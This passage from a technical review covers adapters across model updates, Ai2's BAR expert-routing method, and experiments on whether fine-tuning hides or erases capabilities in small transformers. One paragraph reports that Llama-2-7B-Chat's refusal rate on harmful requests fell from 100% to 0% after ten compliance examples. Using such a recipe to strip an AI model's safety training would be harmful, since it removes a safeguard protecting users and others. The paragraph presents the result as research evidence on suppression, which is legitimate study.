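Chen and colleagues tested plain re-attachment. They imagine a phone whose language model stores its owner's preferences in an adapter, and whose manufacturer then updates the main model. One test used data from 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films, choosing from 15 tags. The team trained an adapter for each person on Qwen3-4B, then attached it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a further-trained version with the same architecture. In the table, "correct answers lost" is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one got wrong.

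| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 58.9% | – |
| New model with the old personal adapter | 51.6% | 23% |
| New model with a general film-tagging adapter | 44.5% | 37% |
| New model, adapter retrained on the person's own tags | 58.3% | 17% |
| New model, adapter distilled from the old model | 58.1% | 13% |

The old adapter did worse on the new model than on the old one for 18 of the 19 people. It still beat the general adapter, but by only about half the margin it had on the old model.

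Distillation recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The team trained a new adapter to match the probabilities that the old model, with its adapter attached, gave each tag on up to 128 film descriptions. This didn't require the person's own tags. However, most of these films had been in the old adapter's training data, where the old model largely reproduced the person's tags, so a result close to retraining isn't surprising. When the new model wrote the film descriptions itself, accuracy reached 55.7%.

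For three larger updates that changed the model's architecture, the team also ran a control in which the teacher was the old model without personal training. The student then scored 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model. With the personal teacher, it scored between 0.3 points below and 1.9 points above. The prompts and the training were the same, so the preferences must have come from the personal adapter.

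A developer who wants to keep a behaviour in an adapter should therefore also keep the model it was trained on. The 35-megabyte adapter file is reliable only with that model, which takes up several gigabytes. With both, the developer can always run the old behaviour or distil it into a later model.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained adapters on Mistral-7B, trained the model further on a set of instructions and answers, and then attached the old adapters to the updated model.

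| Benchmark | Updated model, no adapter | Old adapter re-attached | New adapter trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 87.46% | 90.24% | 90.67% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.06% | 85.01% | 86.05% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.16% | 41.32% | 34.95% |

The old adapters did almost as well as new ones, and better in mathematics. Khan and colleagues argue that this is expected because the difference between an old adapter and a newly trained one is tiny next to the model's full weights. I don't find this convincing. An adapter is itself tiny next to the full weights, so by the same reasoning leaving it off should make no difference, which their results contradict.

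In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it further in four steps, on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and then news, and after each step attached an adapter made for the original model. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the adapter always did worse than it had on the original model but better than no adapter. It worked best after the news step, when the main model had been trained the longest. The team suggests that news resembles the original pretraining data, which would mean that the kind of training in between matters more than the amount.

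They also found that an old adapter can need a different strength. In a test on sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics, searching for better coefficients raised accuracy from 35.6% to 77.2%. The resulting coefficients were 1.9 for the old adapter and 0.6 for a compressed copy of the main model's own change. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 73.4%. The paper's equations are inconsistent about what the lower accuracy figures measure, so they may not be scores for simply re-attaching the old adapter.

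An old adapter can at least save time when a developer has to retrain. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, training from the old adapter reached the target accuracy in a little under half the time needed from scratch. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit, but they compared starting from the old personal adapter with starting from a general one already trained for the new model. Final accuracy with the old adapter was 1.0 point lower after retraining and 5.1 points lower after distillation.

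The type of update may explain some of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues and the *ReLoRA* team mostly simulated updates with adapters of their own, while Qwen's update was a real release that also changed how the model encodes token positions. But Khan and colleagues report that their method also worked when the update changed all the weights. None of these experiments isolates the effect of an RL stage, and the table-making adapter would have to keep working after one. RL changes the weights only slightly, which is encouraging, but Shiromani's measurements show that small changes can still do harm.

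A mismatch between an adapter and its model is also easy to miss, because the adapter loads without an error whenever its matrices have the right shape. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (*Audit Before You Merge*, 2026) found public adapters that had been trained on a different version of the model from the one stated. Including faulty adapters, some of which barely changed the model, inflated the measured interference between adapters by about 10 percentage points.

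### BAR: separate experts joined by a router

Routed experts are much larger than adapters, and the model's router selects among them, whereas someone has to decide when to attach an adapter. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, used routed experts for post-training in a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route).

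Each layer of a standard language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. BAR puts several feed-forward networks, called experts, side by side in every layer. Each layer also has a router, a small matrix used to compute each expert's weight from the current token. The experts share the attention blocks, the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers) and the output layer.

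The team started with a 7-billion-weight model that had already been post-trained for chat and instruction following, and added four experts, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They did this in three steps:

1. They trained each new expert separately, in a model with just two experts. The other one, the anchor, is a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward networks. The mathematics and code experts went through mid-training, SFT and RL, while the tool-use and safety experts had only SFT.
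2. They put the four new experts and the anchor into one model. Where separate runs had changed the shared parts differently, they averaged them.
3. They froze everything except the router and trained it on 5% of the SFT data, with examples from every domain.

How much of the shared part the team could freeze in step one depended on the training stage. During mid-training, they froze all of it. During SFT, they let the embeddings and output layer change, because tool use introduces special tokens that the original model has never seen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a tool-use benchmark with those parts frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. During RL, they had to unfreeze the attention blocks too, because the reward didn't rise at all otherwise. Ai2's blog post on the method, *Train separately, merge together*, explains this by saying that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward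 networks can store, while post-training changes behaviour more broadly.

The team compared BAR with several alternatives on 19 benchmarks. Sequential training further trains the original model on each new domain in turn. Joint retraining trains one model on all the domains together. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) trains a complete, separate model for each domain, then uses the models' feed-forward networks as experts and averages their other parameters.

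| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Sequential training, no mid-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Joint retraining, no mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Joint retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
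| BTX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |

The overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning, where BAR stayed within about a point of the original model.

BAR included mid-training for mathematics and code, while the sequential training and joint retraining it outscored did not, so its lead doesn't show that separate experts are better. Joint retraining with mid-training is the fairer comparison, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR overall. However, it needs the original pretraining checkpoint and has to process every domain again.

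Morrison and colleagues argue that separate experts prevent late RL from damaging what the model learned earlier about safety. The table supports this only weakly, since sequential training scored 93.1 on safety, less than a point below BAR. The gap to joint retraining with mid-training is larger, at 3.6 points, but the two models also differ in other ways.

### What happened to the original model's chat ability

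The anchor expert is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, but the chat score still fell from 48.9 to 38.7. Sequential training, which used no frozen copy, ended with almost the same score.

Most of the loss occurred before the team combined the experts, when the separate two-expert models scored between 38.1 and 42.5 on chat, so averaging the shared parts can't be the main cause. Changes to attention can't be the main cause either. The tool-use and safety experts had the two lowest chat scores, and they never went through RL, the only stage that unfroze attention.

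In the test of the frozen tool-use expert, every weight of the original model stayed fixed, but the model's score on general benchmarks still fell from 42.3 to 38.9. The new expert and the router must have caused the drop, just as an attached adapter can change old behaviour without changing W. Sending every token to the anchor alone would restore the original model exactly in this test, but not in the finished BAR model, because its attention blocks have changed.

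The frozen anchor alone gave little protection. When the team trained the mathematics expert on mathematical SFT data alone, its chat score was 15.7. Mixing in general data of the kind used to post-train the original model raised it to 40.9. The experts for code, tool use and safety had chat scores between 19.8 and 26.4 without the general data and between 38.1 and 40.1 with it.

### Replacing one expert

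BAR's separate experts are more clearly useful for protecting the new skills from one another. The team first replaced only the mathematics expert, using a version that had also been through RL. The mathematics score rose from 43.2 to 56.2, while no other category fell by more than 0.5 points or rose by more than 1.1. They then replaced only the code expert, which had been trained on older data, with one trained on newer data and with RL. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and the largest change elsewhere was a 1.9-point gain in chat.

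Adding experts worked similarly. The mathematics score was 57.9 when the mathematics expert was the only new one and 56.2 after the other three were added. A sequential pipeline offers no comparable protection, as Ma and colleagues showed when mathematics scores fell during their sequential RL training.

The experts aren't fully independent, however. Replacing one means retraining the router and, after RL, averaging the shared parts again. Replacing BAR's anchor is harder because it requires retraining every other expert. *MixtureKit* (2025) criticises BTX for similar averaging of shared parts, because the experts no longer stay separate and intact. It describes an alternative, Branch-Train-Stitch, which connects the experts to a central model and is meant to make adding new ones easier.

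### Storage, running costs and choosing the behaviour

| Method | Extra storage per behaviour | Extra work for each answer | What selects the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoint | A whole model | None, but the server must load another model | A person or program, before the answer |
| Adapter | About 1% of the model at rank 16 | Two small multiplications per matrix | A person or program, before the answer |
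| Routed expert | A full set of feed-forward networks | Several experts run for every token | The router, at every token |

Adapters need by far the least storage, provided the main model stays the same. If it changes, the developer also has to keep the old main model, which cancels much of the saving unless many adapters share that old model.

BAR needs at least four of its five experts active to perform close to its full level. With four active, the overall score was 48.2, compared with 49.1 for all five. With three, it fell to 36.8, and the mathematics score fell from 55.1 to 19.5. Each layer therefore has to run at least four feed-forward networks where the original model ran one, which takes more compute than routing to only one or two experts would.

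Adapters and saved checkpoints have a different drawback, because the system must identify which behaviour is wanted before the model starts to answer. This is easy in some cases, such as when a phone loads its owner's adapter or a user asks for a table. Dinh and colleagues choose an adapter automatically by comparing a description of the task with descriptions of the 28 text adapters in their library. They do this once per task, though, and a chat assistant might have to do it for every message.

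The choice is hardest for behaviours that nobody asks for. Users won't ask the model to admit when it doesn't know something, so an adapter for that behaviour would have to stay attached all the time, alongside any others in use. Adapters used together can interfere with one another. Aharon and colleagues found that naively merging four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Merging them at half strength left the scores about the same as without adapters, but it may also weaken the behaviours they were trained for.

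## Experiments in which fine-tuning hid a capability without changing it

An adapter leaves the earlier weights intact, but ordinary fine-tuning overwrites them, so researchers have to search the changed network for the old behaviour. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used tasks simple enough to make this search practical. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a small adjustment on top, which they call a wrapper. Later work supports the idea that old abilities often survive, but also shows that fine-tuning can teach new ones.

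### Counting tasks with a known procedure

Jain and colleagues' main task was counting how often a letter appears in a string. They built one model with Tracr, a library that converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program counted a's, so the team knew how the model worked before they trained it. They then fine-tuned it to count b's.

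They also trained a model with about 3 million weights in the usual way. Each example was a string of 250 letters from a formal grammar, preceded by tokens that specified a task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters. Pretraining lasted up to 200,000 steps and covered five types of counting and position-finding task. Fine-tuning lasted 10,000 steps and covered only counting b's.

With a task like this, researchers know which number to look for inside the network. They can also generate test strings in which the number of b's is unrelated to the number of a's. Neither is possible for a vague ability such as writing good summaries. Jain and colleagues say that a model has a capability if, for every input of the relevant kind, a linear readout from at least one layer gives the right answer. By this definition, a model can have a capability that never shows in its output.

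### The wrapper

In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a. A model that can count a's can then answer every question about b's by adding one:

new answer = g(old answer), where g(n) = n + 1

Here g is the wrapper. For a string with 12 a's and 13 b's, it gives 13, the correct number of b's. For a string with 12 a's and 7 b's, it also gives 13, which is wrong. After fine-tuning only on strings like the first, where g gives the right answer, one model scored 100% on new strings of that kind and 0% on others, so it hadn't learned to count b's. Its accuracy at counting a's on those other strings had fallen from 100% to 17.5%. Someone who tested only its answers might have concluded that fine-tuning had erased its ability to count a's.

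To test this, Jain and colleagues used examples of the old task to estimate which neurons most impaired performance on it, then deleted those neurons by setting their weights to zero. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, and accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly. In the Tracr model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. This is the team's best evidence for suppression, because deleting so few neurons can hardly teach a network to count. But the method worked only when the fine-tuning data contained the pattern and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was fairly low.

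They also trained linear probes on the output of every layer. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes recovered the number of a's about as well as in the original model, and at similar depths. The test strings didn't have the pattern, so the probes couldn't have relied on the number of b's to predict the number of a's. The deletions showed that the model could still use this information.

### Retraining on the old task

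The third kind of evidence came from a relearning test that Jain and colleagues call reverse fine-tuning. They retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's, at a lower learning rate than before. The control was a model that had learned to count b's during pretraining and had never counted a's.

| Model | Steps needed to count a's well |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, after pretraining with many b-counting examples | 100 to 1,000 |
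| Fine-tuned model, after pretraining with almost none | 3,000 |
| Control that had never counted a's | 4,500 |

The recovery took 3,000 steps, which is more than the "only a few gradient steps" described in the abstract. If the batches held 96 strings, as in fine-tuning, that would be about 288,000 strings. The control needed only 50% more steps, but it also needed a higher learning rate, so comparing steps probably understates the advantage over the control.

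The fastest recoveries are also less impressive than they look, because many of those models had lost little of the skill. The slower recovery of models whose counting had collapsed is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a model can still produce a behaviour it no longer shows.

The team also tried to remove the skill deliberately by training a model to give the number of b's whenever asked for the number of a's. This model relearned the correct answers about as quickly as the other fine-tuned models.

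### When fine-tuning damaged the old skill

How much of the old skill a model lost depended on the learning rate and on how well pretraining had already taught the *new* task. The table shows accuracy at counting a's after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to count b's, using data without the built-in pattern. Accuracy before fine-tuning was at least 99.9% in every case.

| Share of pretraining count questions about b's | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
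|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.0% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 14.7% |

A model that could already count b's needed little further change, so its other skills mostly survived. Longer pretraining also helped. With 30% of questions about b's and the middle learning rate, accuracy was 97.5% after 200,000 pretraining steps and 73.7% after 50,000.

These figures measure answers, so they don't show whether the lost capability was suppressed or removed. The Tracr models give better evidence of real damage. Retraining at a hundredth of the fine-tuning learning rate brought back the old skill after fine-tuning at 0.01, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1. In another Tracr task, finding the fifth-largest letter in a string, all but the lowest learning rate disrupted the layer that sorted the letters.

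The same experiments also produced a new capability. One model saw so few b-counting questions in pretraining that it answered only 27.1% of them correctly. Fine-tuning without the pattern raised its accuracy to 99.8%. The model had learned to count b's, which a wrapper around its old a-counting can't explain.

Two later papers support this limit on the wrapper claim. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) explains mathematically how a simple network can learn a feature absent from pretraining while keeping the useful ones it already had. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning took image models beyond their pretrained ability, raising one measure from 29.9 to 44.6. These results contradict only the stronger claim that fine-tuning merely rearranges what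 pretraining taught, and neither implies that the old abilities disappear.

### Stories with a twist

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on text closer to ordinary language. They pretrained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where each prompt can request features such as a twist or a bad ending. They tried three ways of fine-tuning the models not to write twists, then retrained them on stories that all had twists. The control had seen no twists during pretraining. The table shows how many of the models' stories had a twist, according to a classifier that was right 92% of the time.

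| Fine-tuning data | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stories with twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| No twists, but some prompts ask for one | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists, and another feature labelled as a twist | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fairest comparison is between the control and the model fine-tuned on prompts that asked for twists and stories that lacked them, since both started at 12%. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model had reached 56% and the control 31%. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. If so, the two models differed by only four stories.

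The models' prediction error on twist stories is more convincing evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a lower error than the control ever did. At the lower learning rate, probes for whether a story contained a twist also stayed nearly as accurate as before, though recognising a twist is easier than writing one.

### Recovering a skill by changing the prompt

Changing the prompt leaves the weights the same, so it avoids the doubts that come with retraining. Jain and colleagues tested this approach by using three tokens to introduce questions in the counting task during pretraining. One token could introduce a question about any letter, while the other two introduced only questions about a's. The team then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the first token.

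The model failed when a prompt used that token to ask for the number of a's. It answered perfectly when the prompt used either of the other tokens, provided pretraining had included enough questions about b's. Probes could read the number of a's from the middle layers even when the model gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to one way of asking but left the skill intact.

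Kotha and colleagues (2024) found something similar in natural language, recovering lost skills by changing the prompt. Jain and colleagues cite this work as support for their claim. Doshi and Stickland's rewording experiments extended the idea to models that had been through deliberate unlearning. A developer could try giving the table-making model requests that look as unlike the stage-three mathematics prompts as possible.

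### Facts that survive a collapse in accuracy

Zheng and colleagues ran the clearest test involving facts. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about people in those biographies. Next, they taught it to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people.

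Within 150 steps of that stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The team took checkpoints from throughout the stage, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was nearly 100% for the checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the final one.

The model couldn't have learned the tested answers during retraining, because one person's university reveals nothing about another's and there were 300 universities to choose from. Deeb and Roger proposed this design for unlearning. Zheng and colleagues call such cases spurious forgetting. Their formal definition requires that performance falls after new training and returns after further training on data that shares no knowledge with the old task.

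It is less clear what the model had lost. It must have been more than the question format, because the new questions had the same form. Zheng and colleagues call it "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing that training.

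Changes in the layers nearest the input seemed to matter most. When the team froze those layers, final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 44%. This beat every other method they tried that stored no old data, but most of the loss remained. Freezing layers can also interfere with new learning. In a test of editing facts in an 8-billion-weight model, freezing the bottom six layers reduced the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%.

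*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes, more specifically, that alignment with a task usually reaches only the first few tokens of an answer. A small disturbance to those tokens can spoil the rest of the answer, and a small repair can restore it. This would fit the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who tracked the collapse using only the first token of each answer. A direct test would be to supply that token and see whether the model completed the rest correctly.

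The evidence from larger models is less controlled. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every request, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple behaviour, so ten examples might also teach it to a model that had never had safety training.

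They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes dropped to zero, then rebounded during training on later ones. The rebound is better evidence that the skills had survived, because it happened without further training on the old data.

### Whether later training only suppresses

In these experiments, a behaviour vanished after later training, and an intervention that seemed too small to have taught it brought it back. This suggests that the behaviour had remained in the weights. It doesn't show that later training never removes anything, or that the same result would hold for the much larger models that developers release.

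There is good evidence that the intervention was too small to teach the behaviour when researchers only deleted a few neurons or changed a token in the prompt. The same is true of the invented biographies, because the retraining data didn't contain the answers. The evidence is much weaker when researchers retrained a model on the lost skill itself. The control in the counting experiment learned the skill from nothing in 4,500 steps, and the control in the story experiment eventually wrote twists about as often as the other models. Without those controls, both experiments would have seemed to show a model recovering a hidden skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops formal definitions for distinguishing teaching from elicitation.

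It is less certain that the results extend to released models. The counting models had about 3 million weights and the story models 91 million. Their tasks were narrow, and the wrapper was easiest to find when the researchers had put a shortcut in the data. A real fine-tuning set may contain no such shortcut, or thousands of them, and nobody would know which neurons to delete.

None of these experiments used RL either. Shiromani found that RL changes the weights very little, which makes wrappers plausible there, since a wrapper is a small weight change with a large effect on behaviour. Zhou and Li's puzzle experiment, where a model could still complete solutions that it now rarely started, is more direct evidence that RL can suppress a skill. But it too used a fairly small model and a simple task.

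More recent work also suggests that the answer varies by case. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which stored information outlasted the behaviour that depended on it. It also cites a finding that the accessibility of information inside a model helps predict which models will recover, but doesn't reliably predict which individual facts will. According to *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), two models can perform a task equally well but differ greatly in how much of that ability they keep after the next training stage, depending on how they learned it.

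The length of the later training also matters. In the counting experiments, fine-tuning took a twentieth as many steps as the longest pretraining run. Zheng and colleagues trained for much longer, taking 62,500 steps on the new people after 80,000 steps of pretraining, and could still recover 96% of the old answers. However, their learning rate was 200 times lower than the initial rate in pretraining, and even then the recoverable share had begun to fall. Much longer or more aggressive fine-tuning could remove a capability instead of only hiding it.

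## Fast loss of behaviour and slow loss of representation

If long fine-tuning can remove a capability that shorter fine-tuning only hides, there must be a point in training when hiding becomes removal. Luo, Lee and colleagues looked for that point in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) by continuing to train small models long after they had stopped showing a behaviour. The behaviour disappeared quickly, but the models' internal representation of it lasted for orders of magnitude more steps before it decayed. The team attributes the loss of behaviour and the loss of representation to different causes, which respond differently to the learning rate.

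### An artificial language with interchangeable rules

The main experiments use the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Every symbol in it has several equivalent spellings, like synonyms. In a version small enough to print, the top symbols are A, B and C, the middle symbols are P, Q and R, and the tokens are x, y and z:

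| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | P Q | R P |
| B | Q R | P P |
| C | R Q | Q Q |
| P | x y | z z |
| Q | y x | x z |
| R | y z | z y |

Each sentence starts as a top symbol. One of that symbol's rules replaces it with two middle symbols, and each middle symbol is then replaced with two tokens using one of its own rules. For example, A can become P Q and then x y y x, or z z x z. No pair appears in two rules at the same level, so a reader can always recover the symbols from the tokens. The full grammar allows 24 sentences, three of which can be written with the kept rules alone.

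Luo and colleagues' main grammar has four levels of rules, 24 symbols per level and six rules per symbol, which gives about 11 trillion possible sentences of 16 tokens. They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of each symbol's six rules and fine-tuned the model for up to 10 million steps on sentences that used only the remaining rules. The new data contained no new rules, and nothing in the training objective specifically penalised the deleted ones.

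This design separates using a rule to write from using it to read. In the small grammar, a fine-tuned model should never write z z, but it may still recognise z z as a spelling of P. If the prompt is z z y, the next token should be x, because under the kept rules only Q can follow P, and Q is y x. If z z had meant Q, the next symbol would be R and the next token z. To predict correctly, the model therefore has to recognise z z as P.

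The team tracked three things throughout fine-tuning:

- how often the model's own sentences used deleted rules;
- how well it predicted the last token when the context contained deleted rules but the ending followed kept ones;
- how similar its hidden states stayed when a deleted rule in the context replaced a kept synonym.

They also trained a probe to identify symbols from their kept spellings and tested it on the deleted spellings. The probe can succeed only if the model represents both the same way.

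### Writing stops long before reading

The share of deleted rules in the model's sentences fell from half to nearly zero at every level. During this time and long afterwards, swapping a kept rule for a deleted synonym barely changed the hidden states, and the model's predictions after deleted rules stayed close to the best possible. Much later, the swap began to change the hidden states more, and the predictions worsened at the same time. The model began to represent a deleted spelling as if it stood for a different symbol. The wrapper that Jain and colleagues described would fit only the period before these later changes.

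Prompting did not bring the deleted rules back, even while the representation was intact. The team gave the model the first half of a sentence from the full grammar, in which about half of the rules were deleted ones, and had it write the rest. Nearly all the rules within its continuation were kept rules. But the continuation usually fitted the first half, so the model had processed the deleted rules there correctly.

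The team retrained checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the output again. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights. Checkpoints taken after the behaviour was lost but before the representation was lost relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the control learned them, with the largest advantage at the top. They were slower than the control at the bottom level, because retraining first had to undo the suppression and the control learned that level within very few steps.

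By the last checkpoint, only the top level was still relearned faster than in the control. This is good evidence that the rules at the other levels had been removed, although it comes from a single run. But relearning had started to slow while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. Fine-tuning had kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules, so retraining had more to reverse. Slow relearning can therefore mean that rules were suppressed more deeply, not that they were removed.

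### Suppression time and rule level

The model stopped using the lowest-level rules first and the top-level rules last. If k is the number of rules kept per symbol, the time to suppress the deleted rules at a given level followed roughly:

suppression time ∝ k^(level / 2)

With three rules kept, each level takes √3 (about 1.7) times as long as the one below it. If the lowest level took 100 steps, the next three would take about 173, 300 and 520.

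The proposed reason is that deleting a high-level rule changes the next-token probabilities less than deleting a low-level one. At the lowest level, about six tokens can originally follow a given token within a pair, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, only three can follow it, each with probability 1/3. Each probability therefore changes by 1/6, which gives training a clear signal. At higher levels, more random choices lie between the context and the next token, which makes the change smaller. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) had already shown in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* that correlations between tokens weaken in this way with each level, so a model needs more data to learn the higher ones.

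Pretraining time rises much faster with level than suppression time. With six rules per symbol, learning level four takes about 36 times as long as learning level two, while suppressing level four with three rules kept takes three times as long as suppressing level two. Luo and colleagues think this is because the model reuses representations in fine-tuning that it had to learn from scratch in pretraining.

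The simple formula assumes that k is much smaller than m, the original number of rules. With three of six kept, this isn't really true. The calculation behind it gives a typical probability change proportional to:

√(1/k^level − 1/m^level)

If suppression time is the inverse of this change, the two versions predict somewhat different times, relative to the lowest level:

| Level | Simple formula | Full expression |
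|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The team found that the curves for the four levels lined up under the simple formula. But the two predictions are close enough that plots covering millions of steps might not distinguish them.

A larger gap is that Luo and colleagues justify two of the theory's assumptions only for the lowest level. The theory assumes that the model is a fixed set of features with a simple readout on top, and that the first update's direction persists until the output changes. When they trained a simplified model with fixed features, it matched the real one at the lowest level but was slower at the others. The formula still describes the higher levels well, but why is an open problem.

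### A steady push and accumulated noise

The two losses also depend differently on the learning rate. The models used Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, the distance it travels grows in proportion to the number of steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only with the square root:

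steady push: distance ≈ learning rate × steps

random noise: distance ≈ learning rate × √steps

Suppose a weight has to move by 0.01 to change the model's behaviour:

| Learning rate | Steps under a steady push | Steps under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.000033 | 300 | 90,000 |

Luo and colleagues propose that suppression is a steady change, because every batch favours the kept rules, and that the representation decays through random noise, because the average update neither protects nor damages it. A learning rate three times lower makes a steady change take three times as long and a random change nine times as long. The team fine-tuned at three learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The suppression curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate, and the representation curves did so when plotted against the number of steps times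 the square of the learning rate.

If this holds, a developer who lowers the learning rate threefold must train for three times as many steps to suppress the old behaviour, but those steps take the model only a third as far towards removing it. The behaviour also stays hidden but recoverable for longer.

Earlier theory predicted a similar pattern for stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm. According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), a network with a tiny learning rate first moves towards a region of low error over a number of steps proportional to one over the rate, then drifts randomly within that region over a number proportional to one over the rate squared. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, found that noise from this algorithm changes hidden representations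 while performance stays stable, and that the representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly. Deleted rules never appear in the fine-tuning data, so their representations should be especially prone to drift.

The slow decay can't be caused by training continuing to push against the deleted rules until their representation breaks down. The team tested this by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token whose raw score was more than 8 below the highest one, which makes it about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. The share of deleted rules then stopped falling at a small value, as expected, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before.

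### Pulling the weights back, or letting them shrink

If the representation decays because the weights wander, holding them near their old values should protect it. Luo and colleagues added a small pull at each step:

new weight = weight + learning rate × λ × (pretrained weight − weight)

Here λ sets the strength of the pull. The pull did not slow suppression, which needs only a small change to the weights. With a strong enough pull, the weights stopped drifting and the probe stayed almost perfectly accurate for the whole run. The weakest pull only delayed the loss of the representation. The pull preserves the model's ability to read the deleted rules, but it doesn't make the model write them again, so a developer would still need some way to bring the behaviour back.

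Weight decay, standard in many training recipes, applies the same formula with zero in place of the pretrained weight, so it moves the model away from what pretraining taught. After 1 / (learning rate × λ) steps of decay alone, about 37% of a weight's original value remains. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the usual λ in language-model training. With that λ and a learning rate of 0.0001, decay to 37% takes 100,000 steps.

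In the experiments, weight decay sped up the loss of the representation when it needed less time than noise to cause that loss, and made little difference when it needed more. At a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001, weight decay with the same λ would need a million steps, so it is unlikely to be the main danger in short fine-tuning stages.

### A bilingual model forgets French

The team repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a model with about 34 million weights for 100,000 steps on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French corresponds to the deleted rules, since the model no longer has to write it but might still be able to read it.

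The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. Until about then, though, a French passage still helped it predict the English sentence that followed, and its hidden states still distinguished French sentences from the same words in random order. Both abilities then declined. By the end, a relevant French context helped it predict French little more than it helped a model that had never seen the language.

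The relearning test included a control that such tests often lack, a model pretrained only on English. When the team resumed bilingual training from step 100, the model recovered French almost immediately. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, it relearned French nearly as slowly as the control learned it for the first time. A developer who tested the model only at the end could easily have missed the period when French was suppressed but recoverable. The results were similar when the team fine-tuned on French instead, replaced French with Turkish, or turned off weight decay.

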